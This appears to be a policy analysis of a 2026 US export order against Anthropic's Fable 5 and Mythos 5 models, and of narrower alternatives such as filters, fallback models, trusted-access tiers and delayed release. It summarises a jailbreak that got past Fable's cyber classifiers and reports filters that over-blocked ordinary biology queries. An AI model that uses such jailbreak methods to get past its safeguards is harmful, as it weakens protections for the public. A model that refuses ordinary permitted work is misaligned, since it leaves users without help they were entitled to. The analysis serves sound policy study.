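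BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately makes a specified export subject to a licence. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

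The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That rule is an odd basis for restricting people from other countries, such as a Canadian programmer, and Commerce did not specify in the letter which military-intelligence uses concerned it. Commerce also cited a part of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision seems a better fit.

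The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Seattle who shows a controlled design to a Canadian colleague on a work visa has legally exported it to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

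The order's terms would have let Americans keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A user's location does not show their nationality, and when someone uses a product built on the model, Anthropic may know only which company sells the product. If a hospital's AI scribe had run on Fable, for example, Anthropic could not have known whether the doctor dictating a note was a US citizen.

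Even a very good check would have missed some foreign nationals. If a million users were foreign nationals and Anthropic could identify 99.9% of them, the other 1,000 would still have had access, and each might have put the company in breach of the order. Reddie suggests that shutting down for everyone may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but it is hard to see what else Anthropic could safely have done in 90 minutes.

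Mondaq reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it does, a similar order in future might let American users keep their access. Such an order would probably also be easier for a government to issue, since fewer voters would notice.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order's legality depends on what a foreign user receives.

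A model's weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on the weights alone would affect foreign employees who handle them, and ordinary users would not notice it.

Ordinary users receive only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review argues that giving users this access is not a "release" of the model, because BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself reveal it. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. If access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

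Commerce's best reply may be that people could use the models for distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a rival on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to recovering a program's source code from the finished program, which is also possible with effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover sharing the finished program. The comparison is good, though distillation may be more practical than the essay suggests. Even so, a government worried about distillation could limit how many questions each account may ask without stopping a lawyer from asking ten.

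Rozenshtein also considers the theory that the dangerous answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped a foreign user build such a tool might therefore count as an export. This theory fits the danger much better. However, the letter controlled the two models rather than particular answers, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous ones.

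In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover remote use, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that already exists. He wrote before the letter was public and thought its legal basis plausible, whereas the Harvard essay, written with access to the text, called it "novel and uncertain". The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary use, but no court has tested it.

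The order may also raise a First Amendment problem, because a language model produces text and the Constitution protects people's freedom to publish and receive information. The export regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and US sanctions law exempts "informational materials". The Harvard essay describes both exemptions as expressions of First Amendment values and says that Fable and its answers are arguably informational materials. One of Anthropic's customers has made that argument in court. The government could answer that it was controlling a tool for breaking into computers, whatever opinions appeared in its output. This answer is fairly strong for a working exploit but much weaker for a legal brief, and the order blocked access to the model for both.

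### The government's case

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept this ability from the public. Amazon's researchers got past some of those safeguards within three days of Fable 5's release. Nobody outside a few companies and agencies could know how much further the method would go. On these facts, an official could reasonably prefer to stop access first and investigate afterwards, since a pause is reversible and some of the damage from a serious cyberattack is permanent.

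According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented export controls as a reluctant last resort. If Anthropic did refuse a narrower remedy, the order looks even more reasonable, and the complaint about a sudden shutdown is much weaker. Neither of Anthropic's posts about the order mentions such a request.

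Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI. He added that the government assesses frontier models independently.

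There was also some reason to worry about Mythos 5, although only vetted users had it. Mowshowitz had noted in April that unauthorised users had gained access to the earlier Mythos model, so vetting was not a perfect barrier. But that breach was a failure of account security, and the obvious remedy would have been tighter account controls.

The order's scope is the weakest part of the case. A jailbreak of Fable's safeguards doesn't justify taking Mythos away from defenders who had it because it lacked most of those safeguards. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger, since the letter allowed an American criminal to keep access but not a British engineer repairing a hospital's network.

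### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

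The later post supported the comparison with test results. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable. All eight models that Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is strong evidence that what Amazon obtained from Fable gave attackers almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. Even if the same output was available elsewhere, the technique exposed a weakness in the safeguards that needed fixing. Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It says the jailbreak got through only this margin and did not reach any of the abilities that make Mythos unusual.

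That is plausible, but it depends on Anthropic's reading of a report that outsiders cannot check. The company's account also changed slightly, mentioning exploit code in its post of 30 June but not in its statement of 12 June. The omission matters less if every other model could write the same code, but it shows why the government could not just take the developer's word on the first evening.

Anthropic has proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability and range of attacks. The public cannot judge the other two, though the technique's discovery within three days suggests it was not very hard for experts to find.

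Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risk, Kessler pointed to CAISI. CAISI might have judged the safeguards very strong and still thought the remaining risk too high, or it might have tested the old safeguards only after the order. Its findings would resolve much of this uncertainty, but it has not published them.

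### Which steps the public can check

The six steps from a threat to a restriction give a way to see what is missing.

| Step | What is public about the June order |
|---|---|
| Describe the threat | Commerce cited military-intelligence uses without specifying them; Sacks spoke of a cyber weapon |
| Set a threshold | None |
| Test without safeguards | Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the strongest model for cyberattacks; the government has published no results |
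| Test the safeguards | Anthropic has summarised the Amazon report, its own tests and CAISI's view |
| Compare with what is available | Anthropic has published a comparison; the government has not |
| Choose the scope | The letter shows the scope but gives no reason for choosing it |

The government could hardly have applied an official cyber threshold in June, because Trump had ordered agencies to develop one only ten days before the letter. But it could have stated what it wanted Anthropic to fix and how it would judge the fix. A new classifier and about two weeks of joint work were enough. If officials had set that condition at the start, they might have got the same result without a shutdown, unless Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to act.

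Anthropic also hasn't published the Amazon report or the prompts and answers from its comparison, so nobody else can repeat the tests. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full description of a jailbreak would help people use it. But the new classifier blocks the technique, and an independent laboratory could check the evidence privately and publish only its conclusions.

### Customers who had done nothing wrong

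Legion, a US company that makes software for litigators, sued the government on 23 June. It had used Fable to build its product, and it employs developers in Canada. Nobody had suggested that its software gave bad legal advice or helped anyone break into a computer. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that its market moved so fast that it could never make up the progress it lost while the model was unavailable.

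A company suing for relief has an incentive to describe its losses in strong terms. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, and most products that ran on Claude presumably kept working. The order would have been far more disruptive if it had covered a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

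Companies that used the models for defence had a stronger complaint. On 14 June more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order, writing that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that defenders had only a short time to prepare before attackers made full use of advanced AI, and said the order shortened that time. She added that security teams include many people who are not US citizens, so even a working nationality check would have left some team members without access.

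These harms fell on the people the order was meant to help. In the hypothetical calculation, weaker defences halved or eliminated the benefit of a restriction. Nobody has measured how many flaws went unrepaired during the two weeks Mythos 5 was unavailable, so the actual harm is unknown, but the partial restoration on 26 June suggests that officials came to see it as too great.

The order may do harm that outlasts the shutdown. An expert in cyber law told Bloomberg Government anonymously that developers might stop cooperating with government testers if doing so could lead to an order like this one. Developers might instead cooperate more, hoping to avoid a similar order by keeping officials well informed. Anthropic responded by promising more cooperation.

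### The earlier fight over military use

Anthropic was already fighting another part of the government in court. It had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. When talks failed, the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security on 27 February and 3 March. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

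Both disputes involve national security, but the complaints are nearly opposite. In June the government feared that Claude would help people with things it should refuse, while the Pentagon had feared that it would refuse things the military wanted. The designation restricted government buyers and contractors, not the general public, and did not depend on any dangerous capability in the model.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute before her covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that openly enforcing a contract's terms was neither. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*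 (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record of evidence the government submitted to justify its actions "slim."

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September in a case under a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product works. By two votes to one, the judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation under the statute, whatever the company's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

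The majority's reading could place conflicting demands on any developer that sells to the Pentagon. Refusal training is one of the main safeguards against misuse, and the Commerce Department insisted on strong safeguards in June. But refusal training can now also support a finding that the developer is a supply-chain risk, if it makes the model refuse a task that the military wants. A developer could avoid the conflict if it were willing to give the military a version without the disputed restrictions.

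The Pentagon's ban therefore remains in force for its own systems and contracts, although Anthropic won in California. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

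The public evidence does not show that a desire to retaliate against Anthropic caused the June order, though some people suspected that the order was part of the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Hegseth encouraged them by posting, two days after the order, that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Judge Lin's later finding of retaliation makes the suspicion more reasonable. But a different department issued the June order, Amazon's discovery gave that department a separate reason to act, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. A desire to retaliate may still have made officials less patient with Anthropic.

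### Congress and the courts since June

At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place before the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal agreement. BIS could therefore restrict a model worldwide with fewer checks than it needs to license a single shipment.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

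Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignored the route in Trump's executive order, and that developers now knew this. His reply comes close to an official admission that the voluntary framework is backed by the threat of restrictions.

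Congress has not passed a law that settles when Commerce may issue such an order again. The FRONTIER Act would give the department an express emergency power and define the danger that justifies using it. That would address much of the criticism of the June letter, but the bill is unlikely to pass before it lapses in January.

Anthropic negotiated and never challenged the export order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and interfered with its contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). No ruling in the case appears to be public. Because Commerce has lifted the controls, the government could argue that nothing is left to decide. Legion's best answer may be the reason its chief executive gave for suing, which was that the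 government could do the same to another company at any time.

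## Narrower restrictions and controls placed outside the model

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, it had a new filter on cyber requests. Legion, the legal-software company that had sued over the shutdown, could use the model again, but requests to build an exploit were supposed to go to an older model. Developers and governments have several such measures that restrict only part of a model or some of its users. These measures differ greatly in how much they hinder attackers and in which lawful users they also hinder.

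### Blocking a request, or passing it to a weaker model

Fable's classifiers check both what users ask and what the model produces. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. It tries to block the ambiguous and harmful ones, plus a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

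The biology filter was even stricter, blocking almost all biology queries at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, complained on social media that the word "cancer" set off the filter. A single post is weak evidence, but Anthropic's account makes the complaint believable.

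Even a very accurate filter produces many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that people send 10 million biology requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

Harmful requests blocked: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

Harmless requests blocked: 9,999,000 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

In the invented example, fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would be harmful. In August Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. The same percentage cut in the example's false alarms would leave about 15,000 a day. Everyday health questions and many clinical tasks now get through, but Fable still blocks much of virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use requests,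 but has not published how many harmful ones it misses.

Fable usually passes a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing. By the autumn, Opus 5 was answering the blocked biology requests and Opus 4.8 the cyber ones. For a lawful user, a weaker model's answer is much better than none. The arrangement also limits an attacker to what the weaker model can do, so it is sensible if that model has adequate safeguards or is not itself dangerous.

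A vendor that builds on Fable has to set up the switch to a fallback model itself. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the switch happens automatically in the company's own apps but not in its programming interface, where a blocked request stops. The classifiers also check files and connected records, so a hospital's AI scribe could fail to produce a note because an old letter in the patient's file discusses a toxin. The vendor could configure a fallback, but it would then have to check that both models write safe notes.

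Vendors can only plan for safeguards they know about. Fable also had safeguards against helping people develop rival frontier models, and users could not see them at first. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apologised after a backlash and made the safeguards visible.

Cyber requests are probably harder to filter than biology requests. Anthropic charges customers for requests that its biology classifiers refuse before any answer appears, but not for those that its cyber classifiers refuse. It explains that false positives are rarest in the categories it charges for, which implies that the cyber classifiers wrongly refuse requests more often.

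Anthropic uses a narrower filter for its less capable models. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can scan source code for flaws, but requests to write exploits, test a network's defences or scan finished programs without their source code may go to Opus 4.8. Treating the two kinds of scan differently is a fairly clever way to separate defenders from attackers, since a company normally has the source code of its own software and an outside attacker often does not. It does not work for open-source software, whose code attackers can also read.

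### Trusted access and separate versions

Trusted access depends mainly on who is making a request, whereas a filter screens the request itself. In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate software that screens cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training for security work.

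OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced cyber requests:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening software made almost no difference on this test, because Sol's training still led it to refuse. OpenAI had to train a separate version to serve these users. The 2.0% result covers only the most sensitive work, and Blue's users can still review code, analyse malicious software and respond to incidents with less interference.

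OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their accounts and makes them sign legal statements about how they will use the models. Since September it has also required individual users to have a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

OpenAI also offers different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyber capability. The public version can review code for security flaws and repair them, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers got fuller access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue. The company also applies stricter limits to public accounts it considers high-risk.

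The restriction on exploits hurts defenders, but a hospital scribe or legal drafting tool has no need to write exploits. Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions is more likely to affect those products, because it can interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users can review the action and continue, but in products that use the API, the task stops.

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. It launched in April 2026 for approved companies in the United States, and eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply since September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three requirements: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, proper controls against misuse, and a secure system that only approved staff can use. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

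Rosalind now has two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, while Research supports more advanced biology and requires a further review. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that approved organisations may build internal tools but may not offer the model to outsiders through a product. Academic laboratories at US universities apply through a separate route. A university laboratory in Kenya would need its institution to have a suitable business agreement, so these rules favour large companies and rich universities over some of the people who most need new vaccines.

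Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that approved companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco can use OpenAI's restricted cyber models in security products and in work for customers. A hospital with a two-person security team could then benefit from the models without applying for access itself. But the security company would have to prevent its customers from misusing the product, which adds another place where the safeguards could fail.

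OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, one of the approved defenders, found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that maintainers have published fixes for all four. The agency and its partner CERT-EU also used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws found in that review and confirmed 95% of them. OpenAI chose these examples to promote its programme, but fixes that anyone can inspect are good evidence that restricted access can still help the public.

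Trusted access becomes leakier as it grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker into its account, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is 1 − 0.999^n:

20 organisations: 1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%

200 organisations: 1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

1,000 organisations: 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

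A programme with 20 members is fairly safe but helps few defenders, while one with 1,000 members is likely to have a leak within a year or two. That may be acceptable, because the developer can close a misused account and the attacker never gets the weights. But the developer needs to monitor approved accounts even after careful vetting.

### Limits by place, and delayed release

The June order against Anthropic was meant to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic could not check which users were foreign nationals. The think tank R Street also objects that commercial software can easily disguise a user's location, and that the order did not stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad. R Street infers that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track.

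Geographic limits can work for a few hundred known customers, but not for millions of people who signed up with an email address. OpenAI offered Rosalind only in the United States for its first five months, and could enforce this because it had already verified each organisation and its users. Even where these limits work, they don't stop domestic attackers.

A delayed release restricts everyone temporarily. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the US government's request. There were roughly 20 approved customers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, so it is unclear how much say officials had in choosing individual partners. Quartz (2026)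 reports that the public release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

OpenAI cooperated but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, complained that officials were choosing customers company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection is to the procedure, so a law with published criteria could address it without ending staged releases.

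The value of the delay depends on what people did in those 13 days. At the rate they patched the flaws Anthropic reported in the spring, open-source maintainers would have fixed only about 22 serious ones. The time was probably more useful for testing safeguards. OpenAI continued its tests with outside experts during the preview and wanted to learn whether its filters blocked too much legitimate work.

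Most customers lose little from a short delay because they keep the model they already have. The hospital's scribe would still work, though its notes might be slightly worse than the new model's. But Astra's staged release caused enough frustration that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

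### What each user loses

The table compares how the measures affect four lawful users and an attacker, assuming that all five depend on the same hosted model and that the developer applies each measure competently.

| Measure | Hospital note-taker | Legal drafting tool | Security tester | Vaccine laboratory | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block cyber and biology requests | A few notes, through false alarms | Almost nothing | Exploits and network tests | Most work on viruses | Direct help, unless a jailbreak works |
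| Pass those requests to a weaker model | Some quality in a few notes | Almost nothing | The stronger model's extra skill | The stronger model's extra skill | The stronger model's extra skill, unless a jailbreak works |
| Trusted access to the whole model | The model, unless its vendor gets approval | The model, unless its vendor gets approval | Time spent applying, or the model if refused | Time spent applying, or the model if refused | The model, unless he gets into an approved account |
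| Separate public and vetted versions | A few notes, through false alarms | Almost nothing | Time spent applying, or advanced cyber help if refused | Time spent applying, or advanced biology help if refused | Dangerous help, unless he beats the filter or gets into an approved account |
| Limit by nationality | Foreign staff, or all staff if nobody can check | Foreign staff, or all staff if nobody can check | Foreign team members, or the whole team | Foreign researchers, or the whole laboratory | Nothing if he is a citizen; some convenience if he is not |
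| Two-week delay | Two weeks of possible improvement | Two weeks of possible improvement | Two weeks of better tools | Two weeks of better tools | Two weeks |
| Shutdown | The product, until its vendor changes model | The product, until its vendor changes model | The model | The model | The model, but not its rivals |

Separate versions look best in most cases. While the filter holds, they deny an attacker nearly as much help as a shutdown does, and they barely affect the note-taker and the legal tool. They mainly harm security testers and vaccine researchers who deserve approval but do not get it. A limit by nationality is the worst option, since it can disrupt all four lawful users and may not affect the attacker at all.

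These conclusions depend on how well the filters work. If jailbreaks are common, attackers can get dangerous help from the public version anyway, and limiting the whole model to trusted users becomes more attractive despite the drawbacks for hospitals and law firms.

### A test of proportionality

A restriction is proportionate if it reduces the danger, no narrower measure would do about as well, and the benefit justifies the drawbacks. European courts use a similar test when they review limits on people's rights, and the European Commission would have to meet a similar test before withdrawing a model.

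The comparison with narrower measures often decides the matter. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous model added $4 billion a year in expected harm. Suppose that withdrawing the model would prevent all of this harm at a cost of $1 billion, while a filter would prevent 80% of it at a cost of $50 million. Withdrawal looks worthwhile on its own, because $4 billion is more than $1 billion. But a government that already has the filter should compare the extra harm prevented with the extra cost:

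Extra harm prevented: $4 billion − $3.2 billion = $0.8 billion

Extra cost: $1 billion − $0.05 billion = $0.95 billion

Withdrawal fails the test. Now suppose that someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and the filter prevents only 10% of the harm:

Extra harm prevented: $4 billion − $0.4 billion = $3.6 billion

The extra cost is still $0.95 billion, which easily justifies withdrawing the model until the developer repairs the filter, for example for two weeks if the repair takes that long.

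Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. If a jailbreak reaches only the safety margin or unlocks a single harmful behaviour, the developer can usually block that behaviour and keep the rest of the model available. A universal jailbreak leaves the developer no obvious request to block. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying emergency measures immediately if it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, but has not specified when it would withdraw a model.

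Even a universal jailbreak does not require cutting off every user. Vetted defenders already have the restricted abilities, so the jailbreak gives them little new. A product that accepts only fixed inputs and returns only fixed outputs could also stay online if testers confirmed that nobody could use it to reach the dangerous abilities. The restriction would still be close to model-wide, since most products accept free text.

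On the public evidence, the June order does poorly on this test, since a new classifier was enough to fix the weakness. But the classifier did not exist on 12 June. In the meantime, Anthropic could perhaps have sent almost all security-related requests to Opus 4.8, much as it had done with biology at launch. That might have disrupted ordinary programming, because the technique resembled routine work on code, but Fable would still have been available for unrelated tasks such as writing legal briefs.

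Thieves who steal a model's weights can run their own copy, which filters and account checks on the official service can't block. Only a measure that applies to the model wherever it runs, such as an order barring cloud companies from hosting it, could reach that copy. Switching off the official service helps while the thieves are still copying the weights or can still get into the developer's servers. After that, it mainly takes the model away from defenders, whose attackers can still use it.

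### After the weights are public

An open-weight release legally gives every downloader the same control over the model that a thief would get by stealing the weights. Users can leave out the separate classifier and train away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot stop them by closing an account. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that policymakers should consider arrangements between fully open and fully closed release.

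Delaying publication of a model's weights works, but the delay has to start before any release. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers, let outsiders test it with its safeguards removed, and publish the weights only if the results were reassuring. If the testers found a dangerous capability, the developer could keep hosting the model with filters.

The US review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks this is a mistake because publishing a model's weights does not make it safer. He cites a researcher who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make a dangerous virus, and got an answer. The answer shows that the safeguards were gone, but not that following it would have produced the virus.

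MacCarthy would ban dangerous open-weight models that fail their assessments. He accepts that people could still share copies. But most users get models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach those companies. A ban would make a model unattractive to ordinary businesses and somewhat harder for a careless criminal to obtain. MacCarthy concedes that it would do much less against a capable attacker with his own hardware or anyone who uses a foreign host. He hopes cooperation with China could close part of that gap.

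Export controls have a similar limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that controlled the export of advanced chips and some closed models' weights but excluded published weights. The exclusion made some sense, since a licence requirement cannot keep a file inside a country once anyone can download it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

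The lawyer Joe Khawam argues that controls can still work after a model's weights are published if they target the right bottlenecks (Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They can cover unpublished weights and the advanced chips needed to run large models quickly. Restricting chips limits how many copies an attacker can run at once, which could matter a great deal for a campaign against thousands of networks. It matters less to someone who needs prolonged help with one biological experiment and can rent a few chips.

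A Just Security article objects that export controls on open models would require developers to identify their users, which would end open access but do little to prevent domestic misuse. A later Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Both objections are strong when a comparable Chinese model is already available, but weaker when a model is well ahead of every published rival, because keeping its weights private would preserve the gap between it and what anyone can download.

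US policy on Chinese models was unsettled in late 2026. The legal site Lawfare describes talk of making companies liable for hosting them, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. In November the administration was considering requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). A disclosure rule might discourage a hospital from using such a model, but an attacker would ignore the rule.

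### Regulating uses

Supporters of use-based rules want governments to regulate what people do with models rather than the models themselves. A medical regulator would check AI medical scribes, a court would discipline a lawyer who filed invented cases, and the police would pursue anyone who broke into a network. Developers could experiment freely, and each rule would come from people who understand the field. The approach also works equally well for open and closed models because it doesn't depend on who holds the weights.

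The main weakness of use-based rules in this context is that they do little to deter an attacker who is already willing to break the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that these rules can be more burdensome than they sound, because they can apply to every hospital and law firm that adopts AI rather than to a few model developers. If compliance costs 10,000 organisations $50,000 each, the total is $500 million, and some of them will decide not to use AI at all.

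The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* opposes model-level control for another reason, which is that a mix of open and proprietary models would spread defensive tools widely. The argument is a good one in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same abilities to repair their systems, but much less convincing in biology, where better access to a model does not give the public a vaccine.

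### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful models. Their rules would cover a developer if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten US companies work at this level. Banking and insurance regulators already use this approach for companies whose risky products change quickly.

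Their case rests largely on the faults of thresholds for individual models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, yet it almost certainly used too little training computation to be covered by a Californian bill of that year. Models like these also perform better when given more time on a question, which a measure of training computation does not capture.

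Training computation is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and a law would have to specify whether that work counts. States could set different rules, and a developer could arrange its work to stay just below the threshold. A company's total spending is easier to measure and harder to disguise than its training computation.

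Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't involve a released model. The Hugging Face breach, for example, came from OpenAI's own testing, and no restriction on customers would have prevented it. An inspector could check whether staff can sabotage internal systems or steal research secrets. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed something similar in November. According to ASPI, it would place independent safety monitors inside AI companies and pursue "emergency brakes" for dangerous models.

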